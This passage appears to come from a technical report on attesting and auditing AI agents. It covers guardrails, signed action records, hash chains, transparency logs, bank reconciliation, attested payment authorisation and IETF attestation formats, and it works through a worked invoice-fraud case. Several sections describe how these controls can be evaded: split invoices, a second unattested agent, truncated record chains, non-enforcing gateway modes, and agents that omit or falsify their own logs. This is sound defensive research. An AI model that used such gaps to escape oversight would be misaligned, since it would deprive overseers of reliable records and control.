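AEGIS also assumes that the operating system's kernel, the collector and the job scheduler are trustworthy. This is reasonable for a computing centre that monitors its users' agents on its own machines. In the invoice case, the insurer would need a TPM or TEE to show that the kernel and collector were approved versions. Half a second may also be too late, since the bank may already have sent the money. The 10,000-euro limit should therefore be enforced by a guardrail that acts before the payment. A monitor is more useful for catching events such as an unexpected network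 connection.

Limits can also come from an agent's own description of its skills. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) presents AgentTrust, a tool that reads this description and sends the agent requests that fall inside, outside or just beyond it. For a weather agent that offers only current conditions, a question about last winter's snowfall is just beyond the description. AgentTrust compares the agent's replies with a record of the tools it used. If an agent refuses a request after already using a tool it never declared, AgentTrust reduces its whole trust score to zero. A language model grades the replies, and Red Hat acknowledges that this model may share the agent's failings.

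### Split invoices that pass every check

Suppose a supplier wants 48,000 euros for work that nobody ordered. It sends five separately numbered invoices for 9,600 euros each, this time with no hidden instructions. The approval rule checks each invoice total on its own, so it would have caught five instalments of a single invoice but allows these five invoices.

| Check | What the signed evidence contains | Outcome |
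|---|---|---|
| Policy file | The hash of the approved rule | Matches |
| Guardrail | Five hashes, each covering a 9,600-euro request and the decision "allow" | All valid |
| Model test | The model's hash and its score of 96% | Matches the auditor's result |
| Observed actions | Five payments through the approved bank interface, each below the limit | Within limits |

Every signed statement is true, yet 48,000 euros have left the company without anybody's approval. The fault is in the rule, which the insurer accepted when it recorded the hash. Microsoft acknowledges a similar weakness in its toolkit, which judges each action separately. An agent allowed to read a customer database and post messages can publish the customer list in two permitted steps. Microsoft says it is developing rules that cover sequences of actions.

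A better approval rule would add up all payments to the same supplier over 30 days. The first invoice would pass, but the second would bring the total to 19,200 euros and require approval. However, a regular supplier that bills 3,000 euros a week would reach 12,000 euros with its fourth invoice, so managers would have to approve many routine payments and might stop looking at them closely. A fraudster could still avoid approval by using several company names or leaving more than 30 days between invoices. The guardrail would also need a record of past payments, and the hardware would have to protect that record as well as the rule, because a company that could reset it could make every invoice look like the supplier's first.

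Because the rule is fixed logic, the insurer can check it for faults by running it on last year's payments and known frauds to see which payments it would have allowed.

Even when a rule is faulty, proof of execution prevents the company from falsely claiming that the check was on when somebody had switched it off. The company and the insurer both know which rule ran, so any dispute is about whether that rule was good enough. Jin and colleagues defend their system on these grounds, arguing that it protects users from developers who falsely claim to have safety measures. Schnabl and colleagues add that attested tests can catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version of a model.

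If nobody on the insurer's side has read the policy file, a valid proof could do harm by making a weak rule look as if an expert had certified it.

### Duties without an exact rule

The approval requirement was fairly easy to translate because it contains a number. A duty to keep an agent under "appropriate human oversight" is much harder to translate. Hardware can show that a manager's key signed the approval for the 48,000 euros at 16:02, and measured software can record that the invoice was on the screen for four seconds. Neither can show that the manager read the invoice, understood it or felt free to refuse, or even that the manager was the one who used the key.

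The company could attest to substitutes, such as how long each invoice stays on the screen or how many payments a manager rejects. A manager who approves 300 payments in an hour averages 12 seconds on each, which is good evidence of poor oversight. Good figures are weaker evidence of good oversight, especially once people know what is being measured. If the contract requires 30 seconds per invoice, a manager can leave the invoice open and do something else.

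What counts as "appropriate" also varies. Four seconds may be plenty for the monthly rent but far too little for a first payment to an unknown supplier. Whoever writes a policy file has to decide such cases in advance, whereas a regulator can examine the circumstances afterwards. Part of the duty also involves things outside the computer, such as whether managers have the training and time to do the job.

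A language model could apply a vague standard to each case as it arises. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) uses this approach and is probably the closest attempt so far to attesting legal compliance. It is meant for regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators observe an AI system before it goes on the market. For each user request, KNOX produces an attested manifest that lists the tools the agent should use and the laws that apply. The prototype covers GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and HIPAA, the US law on health data.

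A monitor in a TEE checks each action against the manifest before the agent carries it out. To apply the law, the monitor describes the action by its sender, its recipient, the person concerned, the type of data and the conditions of the transfer. A fixed judge model then decides whether the law allows the action. KNOX records the actions and verdicts in a form that several regulators can verify independently, and its attestations add less than 1% to the running time.

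The hardware can prove that the judge model received a particular description and answered "allow". A regulator who accepts that answer is relying on the model's reading of the law, which may be wrong, and on a description that may omit something important. If the model had to assess human oversight of the 48,000-euro payment, it would have only the manager's signature and the four seconds on the screen, and would have to guess whether the manager had been paying attention.

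## Records of what the agent did, and what they can omit

To settle the dispute over the 48,000 euros, the insurer needs a record of what the agent ordered, who authorised the payment and how the bank responded. Hardware can tie such a record to a measured machine, but it can't show that the record is true or that the company made no other payments.

### What an action record contains

Sokolov (2026), in *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, calls a signed record of this kind an action evidence package and proposes a short list of fields for it. The document is one person's draft, which no IETF group has adopted.

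| Field | In the invoice case |
|---|---|
| Action identifier | A number that the company uses only once |
| Authority | Hash of the manager's signed approval |
| Action | Hash of the payment order |
| Outcome | Hash of the bank's reply |
| Previous record (optional) | Hash of the record before this one |
| Platform evidence | Hash of the hardware evidence that belongs to the record |

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) describes a much fuller format. It covers the whole exchange: the user's prompts, the model's replies, each tool call and its result, and the model's reasoning where the provider discloses it. An investigator could use such a record to find the invoice text that the agent read before it paid.

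In both formats, the company's own software fills in the fields, so, in Sokolov's phrase, "the witness is also the suspect". A signature reveals only changes made after signing. In the August revision of the conversation format, Birkholz and colleagues still warn that an agent which controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries. Their format therefore has a separate field for the program that made the recording, so that a reader can decide whether to trust that program.

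### Binding a record to a quote

A TPM quote has room for extra data from the caller, and this is where the record goes in. The insurer's verifier sends a nonce. The server hashes the record, combines that hash with the nonce, and asks the TPM for a quote:

extra data = H( H(record) || nonce )

The TPM signs this value together with the registers that describe the machine's software. The verifier later receives the record, repeats the calculation and compares the results. If they match, somebody submitted this record's hash to this TPM after the verifier created the nonce, while the registers held these values. TEEs can do the same with their 64-byte field, and Sokolov presents only the combination with action records as new.

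The TPM's quote has to include the record's hash. If the record only referred to a quote, the company could later write a different record that referred to the same one. The approved software must also control who can submit hashes to the TPM. Otherwise an administrator could log in to a correctly measured server, write a false record by hand and have the TPM sign its hash.

### The first experiment: an emulated TPM

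Sokolov tried the method on a single developer's computer, using a program that imitates a TPM. A simulated start-up filled four registers. For the model's measurement, one register held a labelled hash instead of the hash of an actual model file. Sokolov wrote a synthetic action record, combined the hash of its outcome with a fresh nonce, and obtained a quote. A minimal substitute verifier then checked the signature, the nonce and the registers.

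| Case | What Sokolov changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good state | Nothing | Attested |
| Swapped model | Put a different hash in the model's register | Contested: valid signature, wrong registers |
| Replay | Sent the first quote again in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
| Forged outcome | Presented a different outcome with the first quote | Rejected |

These verdicts concern the machine. Sokolov adds a separate verdict on the action, which the verifier reaches from the record and the company's policy. The action can be authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate. A payment can then be both authorised and contested, if the record contains a valid approval but the registers show that the server was not running the expected model. An insurer with only the log would see a properly approved payment. The synthetic record was authorised in every case, so the experiment did not test unauthorised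 or indeterminate actions.

The binding also can't show that the model would produce the same result again. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a third party who reruns the model on the same invoice may get a different answer. The quote links this outcome to this machine state, and the insurer has to accept the outcome as recorded.

### The second experiment: Veraison

For the later draft, Sokolov replaced the home-made verifier with Veraison, an open-source verifier that began at Arm and now belongs to the Confidential Computing Consortium. The TPM was again emulated. This time Sokolov put the hash of the record's outcome in a register and only the nonce in the quote's extra data. Sokolov gave Veraison the TPM's public key and the expected register values, then submitted three quotes. For each, Veraison returned a signed verdict and a number for the state of the machine's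 software.

| Case | Overall verdict | Value for the software |
|---|---|---|
| Good state | Affirming | 2, an affirming value |
| Hash of a different outcome in the register | Contraindicated | 33, a warning |
| One byte of the signed quote altered | Contraindicated | 99, a problem with the signature |

"Contraindicated" means that the verifier found a reason not to trust the evidence. The numbers separate two failures with the same overall verdict. A 33 points to unexpected register contents, while a 99 means that the evidence itself does not verify.

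The exercise also showed that Veraison issued a nonce for each session, but its reference scheme for TPMs never compared that nonce with the one in the quote. An old quote with a valid signature and matching registers could therefore have received an "affirming" result. Sokolov did not test this by submitting an old quote, and the flaw is in a community-maintained example, not a commercial service.

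The fix is for the scheme to extract the nonce from the quote and pass it to the appraisal policy, which then compares it with the session's nonce and returns "contraindicated" if they differ. If the verifier can't do this, the surrounding application must compare the nonces and reject a mismatch. An insurer can test for the problem by replaying an old quote to its own verifier.

Putting the record in a register also makes verification harder, because every new record changes the register's value and nobody can list the expected values in advance. Sokolov avoided this by preparing a single record and giving Veraison the exact result. In regular use, the verifier would start from the approved start-up value and recalculate the register's value from the records it is shown. In the toy register from the section on security hardware, an approved start-up ends at 19. If the hash of the payment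 record is 4, the new value is (7 × 19 + 13 × 4) mod 101 = 84. If the company later shows the insurer an altered record with a hash of 5, the verifier calculates 97, which does not match the signed 84.

The two experiments show that the method works as a protocol. Neither used real hardware or the record of a real agent, and the second did not check authorisation or use the draft's proposed fields. A physical TPM would protect the signing key better, but it would still sign a hash without checking that the record was accurate. If a bug made the approved runtime record "payment accepted" when the bank had refused the payment, the quote would still be valid. The insurer would have better evidence if the record included a reply signed by the bank.

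### Coverage

Even a true record can leave things out. Its coverage is the share of relevant actions it contains. Suppose the bank made 412 payments from the company's account in March and the agent's records contain 411 of them. Coverage is 99.8%, but the missing payment could be one for 48,000 euros.

Gaps in these records are often accidental. *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed*, an article by the developer of AgentTrace, a tool that records coding agents, gives several examples. The recorder may start after the session has begun, the agent may launch a program that the recorder does not follow, or a network request may bypass the point where the recorder listens. AgentTrace can link its entries with hashes, but an intact chain proves only that nobody changed the recorded events. The developer wants every report to state its gaps next to the events and to label each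 fact, for example as observed, inferred or missing.

Attestation can improve coverage within one machine. If approved software carries all of the agent's traffic and records it before passing it on, the agent can't easily act without leaving a record. But this evidence doesn't cover other machines. The company could run an attested agent for routine invoices and a second, unattested agent for the rest. The first agent's records would all be true and complete, and every quote would match, but none would show the 48,000 euro payment. An employee could also make the payment through the bank's website.

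Four remedies deal with different parts of this problem.

| What happened to the 48,000-euro payment | Hash chain | Public log | Bank's records | Gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company deleted its record a week later | Reveals a gap if later records exist | Still holds the record, if the company registered it | Reveal the payment | Does not help |
| A second, unattested agent made it | Does not help | Does not help | Reveal the payment | Blocks it, if every payment route is gated |
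| The runtime invented the manager's approval | Does not help | Does not help | Do not help | Blocks it only if the bank checks the approval itself |

### Hash chains and counters

In a hash chain, each record contains a sequence number and the hash of the record before it. Under Toraman's (2026) draft, *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, a verifier must receive the whole chain from record 0 and check that no number is missing or repeated and that each hash matches the preceding record. If the company removes record 300 from a chain of 412, the numbers jump from 299 to 301 and the hash in record 301 doesn't match record 299.

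Removing the end of the chain leaves no such trace. If the 48,000-euro payment is the latest record, number 411, the company can hand over records 0 to 410, which still form a valid chain. It could also keep two chains, one for the insurer and one for itself. And if it controls the signing key, it can change an old record, then recalculate and re-sign everything after it.

Toraman uses checkpoints to detect when the end of a chain is missing. A checkpoint is a separately signed statement of the latest sequence number and hash. An insurer that received a checkpoint for record 411 on the day of the payment will notice if the company later presents a chain that stops at 410. The checkpoint is useless if only the company has it, since the company can withhold it along with the record. Toraman also tells verifiers to ignore checkpoints they can't authenticate, because otherwise anybody could fabricate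 one and accuse the company of deleting records. A mismatch with an authenticated checkpoint doesn't establish the cause. The company may have cut the chain or kept a second one, or the signer may have made an error.

A TPM register can serve as a chain that the company can't rewrite. In the toy example, the first record moved the register from 19 to 84. A second record with a hash of 7 moves it to (7 × 84 + 13 × 7) mod 101 = 73. If the company withholds the second record, the verifier calculates 84, but a fresh quote contains 73. Restarting the machine clears the register, so the insurer should collect a quote before each planned restart and ask about any other restarts the TPM has counted. TPMs also have counters that keep their value through a restart and that software can raise but not lower. If the approved recorder raises one of these counters with each record, a count of 412 with only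 411 records shows that a record is missing.

Chains and counters cover only events that reach the recorder. The second agent's payment never reaches it, so the sequence of records has no gap to show that the payment is missing.

### Append-only public logs

A company can't rewrite a chain if somebody else keeps a copy. The IETF's general design for this is SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and became a proposed standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026. It was written with software suppliers in mind, but the log accepts any signed statement, and several drafts adapt the design to agents.

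The company signs a record and submits it, or only its hash, to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and whether the submission meets its admission rules, then adds the submission to its log and returns a signed receipt, which anyone can verify without contacting the service. The log must prevent anyone from deleting, changing or reordering entries, and everyone with access must see the same sequence. Auditors can replay the log to check this.

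In the invoice case, the log mainly helps by providing an outside date, which a stored quote lacks if the company could have chosen its nonce. If the company registered the quote and the payment record on the day of the payment, the log's own timestamp shows that both existed by then. The order of log entries is weaker evidence, because companies can sign statements in one order and submit them in another.

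A log makes a statement harder to take back, but it can't make the statement true. Birkholz and colleagues write in RFC 9943 that registration proves only who issued a statement. They add that issuers can register some statements and hold back others, and they advise relying parties to reject any statement that lacks a receipt. This works when the company wants to rely on the record, for example to prove that a manager approved the payment, but not when the company would rather nobody knew about the payment, because it then has no reason to present a record.

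The insurer also has to trust the log's operator or check its work. Toraman notes that a receipt alone does not prove to somebody offline that the service shows everyone the same history. Checking that requires someone to monitor the log and compare copies. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) gives the log to an independent evidence custodian, which checks for missing sequence numbers when records arrive. The custodian would then find a gap soon after the event instead of during a claim, but this check would still miss a payment that never received a number.

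Publishing hashes can also reveal more than the company expects. Sokolov warns that a reader who can guess a supplier and an amount can hash the guess and compare it with the published hash. With 500 possible suppliers and every amount up to 100,000 euros in cents, there are about 5 billion combinations, which a modern graphics card can try in seconds. Adding a long random value to each record before hashing prevents this, but the company has to keep the value so that it can disclose it to the insurer.

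### Matching records with the bank's

The bank's own list of payments includes those that the company's software never recorded. *Cedulon* (Dogru, 2026) proposes a standard way to compare the bank's list with the company's records. The agent's side produces a signed receipt for each payment, with the payer, payee, amount, time, policy hash and the payment system's reference number. The payment system supplies an authenticated extract for one account and one period. A verifier then looks for payments without a receipt and receipts without a payment.

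Dogru acknowledges that bookkeepers have long reconciled their ledgers with outside statements. The draft adds a format precise enough for two programs to reach the same finding from the same evidence.

This is the first remedy that exposes the second agent. The bank's extract lists 412 payments, the receipts account for 411, and the unmatched one is for 48,000 euros. The mismatch doesn't show who or what ordered the payment, and it may have an innocent explanation, such as a recorder that crashed after the bank had accepted the order. But the company now has to explain a specific payment that the insurer would not have known about from the agent's records alone.

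Dogru treats a clean result as unconditional only if the verifier obtained the payment system's public key independently and states the period under audit. Otherwise, the company could write its own extract and sign it with its own key, or submit an extract that ends the day before the payment. Even then, the comparison covers only one account. The company could pay from an account at another bank, so the insurer needs a list of accounts from a source other than the agent's records.

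If the payment goes through a public ledger such as a blockchain, the verifier can look it up. *Settlement Evidence for Human-Approved Agent Payments* (Toraman, 2026) describes a signed record that links an approved payment to its entry on such a ledger. The verifier can confirm the amount and the recipient there without taking the payer's word. An ordinary bank transfer leaves no public entry, so the verifier would need the bank's cooperation to confirm the payment.

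Other actions are harder to match to an outside record. If the agent sends an order to a supplier, the supplier's system may hold a record of it. In *Agent Auditing Architecture*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) want auditors to be able to connect such records across organisations, from the user's request to the resulting actions. But if the agent reads a confidential file or deletes an entry in the company's own database, no outside party has a record to compare.

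### Releasing keys, weights and payment rights only to attested software

The remedies so far check for omissions after the event. Gating acts earlier by withholding something the agent needs for its job until its machine has passed attestation, so an unattested agent may still exist but can't do that job.

A provider may want to withhold the model itself. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification, not yet at version 1.0, for providers whose customers run a confidential model on the customers' own servers. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of approved serving software, and both the model's builder and a custodian sign it. The custodian's key service sends the server a single-use challenge and checks the server's evidence against the manifest. It then encrypts the model's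 key so that only the attested software can read it, which defeats relay attacks. The software must renew its permission at set intervals or else stop serving the model and erase the key.

In a local test, the reference software released a key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The test used synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, and did not load a model. Another 91 conformance tests passed, but the project ran them itself, and they did not include the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. According to the article, approved software that has a function for exporting the weights can still export them.

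This kind of gate protects the provider more than the insurer. The company couldn't run the same model on an unapproved server, but its second agent could pay invoices using a different model, and the company could also pay them without any model.

The payment right itself is a better thing to withhold. Hawkins (2026), in *Attested Payment Authorization for Autonomous Agents*, proposes that the agent create a key inside a TEE and that the company issue an authorisation naming this key, the hash of the approved software, the spending limits and an expiry time. Before it moves any money, the bank or other payment service makes the following checks:

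1. The hardware evidence is genuine and contains a nonce that the checking party supplied for this transaction.
2. The key in the evidence is the one in the authorisation, originated inside the TEE and can't leave it.
3. The software's measurement matches the hash in the authorisation.
4. The key signed the payment order, including its terms.
5. The payment is within the limits, counting earlier payments in the bank's own records, and the authorisation has not expired.
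6. A transparency log holds the authorisation, and no later entry has replaced it.

The second agent fails the first check because it has no hardware evidence of its own. If it relays evidence from the first agent's machine, it fails the fourth, because it can't sign the payment order with a key that never leaves that machine. The scheme would also help with the split invoices from the previous section. If the limits were 10,000 euros per payment and 20,000 euros per week, the first two invoices, for 9,600 euros each, would bring the total to 19,200, and the bank would refuse the third. The company couldn't reset the running total because the bank keeps it. A legitimate payment of 48,000 euros would need its own authorisation, which the company could issue after a manager's approval.

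Hawkins prefers short authorisations that expire on their own to later cancellation, because a cancellation works only if it reaches the bank in time. The scheme makes payments less reliable, since the bank must refuse any payment it can't fully check. A failure at the verifier or the log therefore stops all the agent's payments, including urgent ones. Hawkins wants banks to report such failures separately from real refusals, so that nobody responds to an outage by switching the checks off.

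The proposal is also some way from use. Hawkins wrote in August 2026 that no deployed system consulted an attestation before releasing funds. Hawkins runs a payment service whose key exists only inside an Intel TDX machine, but that service predates the draft and does not follow it exactly.

Gating covers only the routes where someone enforces it. If the company's finance staff can still log in to the bank's website, or a second bank accepts ordinary payment orders, the 48,000 euros can leave without attestation. The insurance contract could require the company to close those routes for supplier payments, and the bank's monthly extract would show whether it had.

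## Standards and formats for exchanging attestations

A bank that releases money only to attested software and an insurer that later reviews the payment must both be able to read the attestation. Chip makers all have their own report formats. If 10 insurers each connected separately to 6 agent runtimes, they would need up to 60 connectors. With a shared format, each party would write one, for a total of 16.

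Most of the work on shared formats happens at the IETF, where anyone can post a draft. A working group may adopt the draft and take over its text, and after review the IETF may publish it as an RFC. Each version of a draft is valid for at most six months, so an expired version doesn't always mean the work has stopped.

*Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines a vocabulary for a verifier's verdicts, and *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines a message that carries them. Both are IETF working-group drafts. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026), an individual draft from Huawei, proposes claims about agents. *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025), a draft that has expired, proposed claims about what an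 agent can do. Outside the IETF, AgenTrust's *TRACE* combines several existing formats in one record for AI agents.

| Document | Job | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Entity Attestation Token (EAT), RFC 9711 | Format for a signed set of claims | Proposed standard, April 2025 |
| Conceptual Messages Wrapper, RFC 9999 | Label that identifies the type of message inside | RFC, July 2026 |
| CoRIM | Format for reference values and endorsements | Working-group draft |
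| AR4SI | Vocabulary for verdicts | Working-group draft, version 10, valid until November 2026 |
| EAR | Message that carries a verdict | Working-group draft, version 04, valid until November 2026 |
| EAT profile for AI agents | Claims about models and permissions | Individual draft, version 01, valid until August 2026 |
| Capability attestation | Claims about an agent's abilities | Individual draft, version 00, expired December 2025 |
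| TRACE | Record of an agent's hardware, policy and tool use | Developer preview |

### Claims, wrappers and reference values

An Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is a signed list of named claims, such as a nonce, a device identifier, the name of the software and whether debugging is on. It can use JSON, a text format, or CBOR, a more compact binary format. A token can contain submodules, each with its own claims, so one token can describe a server's processor, its graphics card and the software on them.

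Almost every claim in an EAT is optional, so a token can be valid even if it contains only a device identifier and gives the insurer no information about the approval check. Applications therefore define profiles, which list the claims that a token must contain and how to encode them. An insurance contract should name a profile, because asking for "an EAT" is too vague.

The same format can hold either the company's evidence or the verifier's verdict on that evidence. An insurer that receives a token has to check the profile and signer to tell which it has.

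Many devices don't produce EATs. A TPM quote and an AMD report each have their own binary layout. The wrapper in RFC 9999 labels such a message with its type, so a bank can pass the evidence to the right verifier without understanding it. A wrapper can also hold several messages, such as the reports from a CPU and its GPU. The verifier still has to check the contents of each message.

CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest) is a format for the reference values that a verifier compares evidence with. A CoRIM file pairs a description of a component with the measurements to expect from it, and its author can sign it. The publisher of the invoice agent's runtime could issue one with each release, and the insurer's reviewer could sign another for the approved policy file. The verifier's owner still has to decide whose files to accept, because a standard format doesn't make a company's own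 reference values independent.

### Verdicts in four tiers

Two verifiers might describe the same fault in different words, so AR4SI gives them eight shared categories of finding, including hardware, executables and configuration. Each finding gets a number in one of four tiers.

| Tier | Standard values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 or 1 | The verifier reached no finding |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | The verifier found this aspect acceptable |
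| Warning | 32 to 95 | The verifier found a problem that the relying party should consider |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | The verifier found a specific reason not to trust the attester |

An insurer can then write one rule for all its policyholders, such as "accept only affirming values for hardware and executables", whichever chips they use. Voit and colleagues list this consistency across hardware and verifiers as one purpose of the vocabulary.

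An EAR message contains the verifier's findings and an overall status for each component examined. It also identifies the verifier and gives the time of issue. Optional fields hold the original evidence and the names of the appraisal policies applied. If these fields are filled in, an auditor investigating the 48,000-euro payment a month later can reconstruct how the verifier reached its verdict.

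A component's overall status can't be better than its worst finding. If the invoice server scores 2 for hardware, 2 for executables and 40 for configuration, its status is "warning" at best. The verifier may assign a lower tier. In Sokolov's experiment, Veraison reported a 33 for the software but an overall status of "contraindicated".

A missing finding does not lower the overall status. In one example from the draft by Fossati and colleagues, a protected area gets the status "affirming" when the verifier has confirmed only its identity. The verifier may have had no reference values for the software inside. An insurer that reads only the overall status might believe that the agent's runtime had been checked. The insurer's rule should require an affirming value for executables and treat a missing one as a failure. The draft also lets whoever requests the appraisal ask the verifier to leave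 out the detailed findings, though it advises against this.

EAR has separate fields for two nonces. The top-level nonce shows that the verdict is fresh, and the nonce next to a component's findings shows that the evidence is fresh. A verifier could appraise yesterday's evidence today and return a verdict with today's nonce at the top level, so an insurer that needs to know the server's state at the time of a payment needs the nonce from the evidence.

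Extensions need similar care, because receivers must ignore claims they don't recognise. If a verifier adds its own claim that the policy file is out of date but leaves the overall status at "affirming", an insurer whose software doesn't support that claim will accept the server. The verifier should also record the problem in one of the standard categories. None of those categories is specifically for a model or a system prompt, so two verifiers may report the same altered prompt under different categories. Fossati and colleagues ask verifiers to document how they label components, which would help.

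The EAR draft is still a little rough. The explanation of one example lists a configuration warning that doesn't appear in the example itself.

Someone still has to relate these verdicts about a machine to a rule. MITRE's *CRAF Annex A Compliance Control Mapping* (2026), a July draft for public review, proposes a signed statement for each compliance control, containing the control's identifier, the evidence that satisfies it, a timestamp and an identifier for the current attestation period. A verifier may issue this statement even when the evidence only partly covers the control. MITRE's list of contents doesn't include the coverage level, so a regulator would have to look it up in the mapping before treating the control as satisfied.

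### Claims about AI agents

RFC 9711 has no claims for model weights or an agent's permissions. Messous and colleagues add such claims in a profile for agents in general, with optional claims for mobile phone networks. Claims about weights and permissions look alike in a token, but they need quite different support.

| Claim | In the invoice case | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | Hash of the weights and architecture | Measured software that hashes the model as it loads it |
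| Input policy hash | Hash of the rules on which inputs the agent may use | Measured software that hashes and applies the file |
| Allowed APIs | Addresses of the accounting system and the bank | A measured runtime that blocks all other addresses |
| Data retention policy | "24h" | Measured software that deletes the data, or else the company's word |
| Training data identifier | Name of the data set | A signed statement by whoever trained the model |

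If a token's list of allowed APIs included a second bank, the insurer could ask why before any money moved. But the claim only declares which APIs the agent may call, so the verifier also has to know that the measured runtime enforces the list.

The profile has no obvious place for the 10,000-euro approval rule. Its input policy covers the context in which an agent may work, such as a region, but not the payments it may make. Messous and colleagues mention that attestation could cover prompts and tools in future.

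One proposal for a rented model is to add a submodule to the attestation token containing the model's identifier, which the verifier can match with an endorsement from the provider. This gives the provider's statement a standard place in the token but doesn't prove which weights produced a reply.

Messous and colleagues also plan for agents whose parts belong to different organisations. Each owner can sign a token for its own part, and a lead verifier sends each token to a specialist verifier that has a list of trusted keys for that owner. The invoice company's cloud provider could then vouch for only the hardware, and the model's publisher for only the model.

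The draft's details need work before two companies could build compatible software from it. Each hash in a token comes with a number from a public registry that identifies the hash function. The draft uses −44 for SHA-384, but the registry assigns −44 to SHA-512. A verifier that follows the registry would reject a genuine token because its hash is 48 bytes long instead of 64. The draft also numbers its claims from a range for private use, so another project could use the same numbers for different claims.

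Huang's draft was more ambitious and proposed that agents attest their functional, reasoning and operational capabilities. Hardware can't measure an ability to reason, so a claim about it would have to rest on an attested test, which has the problems described in an earlier section. The draft had one author and one version, from June 2025, and its abstract gives the wrong RFC number for EAT.

### A TRACE record field by field

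The open-source project AgenTrust publishes TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). AgenTrust describes a TRACE record as a single EAT that an outsider can check without contacting the issuer. Its sample record is about a payments agent, so it fits the invoice case well.

| Field | Contents | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The agent's SPIFFE name | The runtime asserts it; the issuer of the name signs a separate document |
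| Model | Provider, name, version and hash of the weights | The runtime asserts it |
| Runtime | Type of processor and launch measurement | The hardware measures it |
| Policy | Hash of the policy files, version and enforcement mode | The runtime computes the hash, and the hardware signs a value that covers it |
| Data class | A label such as "confidential" | The runtime asserts it |
| Tool transcript | Hash of the record of tool calls, and their number | The runtime asserts it |
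| Build provenance | How somebody built the software | The build service signs a separate statement |
| Appraisal | A verdict, the verifier's address and its policy | The verifier has to sign its own result |
| Transparency | A link to an entry in a public log | The log's operator signs a receipt |
| Confirmation key | The public key for checking the record's signature | The runtime supplies it, and the hardware evidence has to cover it |

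A single signature covers the whole record, which makes every field look equally reliable. Only the runtime field comes straight from the hardware, and even there the sample includes the measurement but not the processor's signed report, which a verifier needs to confirm it. The sample's link for reference values leads to AMD's certificate service. AMD can confirm that the chip is genuine, but it can't know what measurement the invoice company's software should produce.

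The sample's model field contains a hash of the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't release those weights, so the hash would have to come from Anthropic, and the insurer would want Anthropic to sign it.

The appraisal field is the easiest to misread. In the sample, it contains the word "affirming" and a verifier's address but not the verifier's signature, so a dishonest runtime could fill in the same word. The insurer should obtain the verifier's signed result, for example as an EAR message, or appraise the hardware evidence itself. The transparency field is also just a link, so someone still has to check the log's receipt.

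The sample record also has inconsistent dates, with an issue time in June 2025 but a log entry from June 2026. This is presumably a mistake in a made-up example, but a verifier that limits the age of records should reject a real one like it.

### How the preview software fills in the record

AgenTrust's *cMCP* describes the reference implementation, a gateway for tool calls. The agent sends each call to the gateway instead of directly to the tool. The gateway applies a written policy inside a TEE, then allows the call, blocks it or removes part of its contents. It adds each decision to a hash chain and signs a TRACE record at the end of the session.

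The gateway has three modes. In "enforcing" mode, the default, it blocks forbidden calls. In "advisory" mode it logs the violation and lets the call through, and in "silent" mode it neither logs nor blocks anything. The hash of the policy files is the same in all three. If the invoice company's gateway were in advisory mode, it could load the approved rule, find that nobody had approved the 48,000 euros, and still forward the payment order. The insurer therefore has to check the mode as well as the hash.

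In June, *cMCP* described the gateway as measuring only the policy hash into the hardware report at start-up. By October, the gateway also measured its installed code and its configuration, including the mode. This closes an important gap, provided the insurer has approved the measured code.

For each tool call, the record lists the tool's name, the class of data and the decision, but leaves out the details to protect privacy. A record of the disputed payment would show that the gateway allowed a call to the bank's payment tool, but not the amount, the recipient or the manager who approved it. To connect that entry with the 48,000 euros, the insurer would also need the payment order and some link between the order and the gateway's log.

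The gateway produces one record per session unless the company configures it to produce one per call. By default, its hardware evidence counts as fresh for 24 hours. A bank that makes a decision on each payment would want one record per call and a much shorter freshness period.

Developers can try the software on an ordinary laptop, where it produces a signed record with no hardware proof behind it. AgenTrust makes this clear in its documentation, but an insurer whose software checks only the signature could still accept the record.

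*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) gives a fairly frank account of what TRACE had not finished in July. Siddique is chief platform officer at OPAQUE, the company that originated TRACE. The project had tested its AMD and Intel verifiers with real hardware evidence from Microsoft's and Google's clouds, but had not done the same for TPMs. Work on the public log was under way. The project had yet to add build provenance and support for confidential GPUs, although the sample record already has a field for build provenance and AgenTrust lists the NVIDIA H100 as a supported platform. It also had yet to conform to the IETF's emerging attestation standards, which it needs to do if records are to work across different implementations.

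The format is also changing. The June sample uses a profile identifier for version 0.1, and the October software uses one for version 0.2 under a different web domain. A verifier that accepts only the first identifier will reject newer records. AgenTrust warns of further incompatible changes before version 1.0.

### Stated limits

According to Siddique's July article, a TRACE record currently covers activity at the gateway. It shows which tools the agent called, how the policy treated each call, and which policy was loaded, but not what the tool's server did next. This is narrower than the proof of "what an AI agent decided" promised on the speaker page for CC Summit, the June conference where Siddique launched TRACE. Siddique adds that attestation doesn't show that the policy is the right one, and that the design assumes attackers have no physical access to the machine.

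Mboizi (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that TRACE's documentation also excludes the model's chain of thought and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. Mboizi notes that a record can't prove that an agent's decisions were correct, safe or lawful.

The gateway's limitations document covers more practical risks that the first phase leaves open. Performance-monitoring tools may capture the data in tool calls, someone may inject configuration settings while the gateway is running, and a developer may install a malicious package whose name closely resembles that of the real one.

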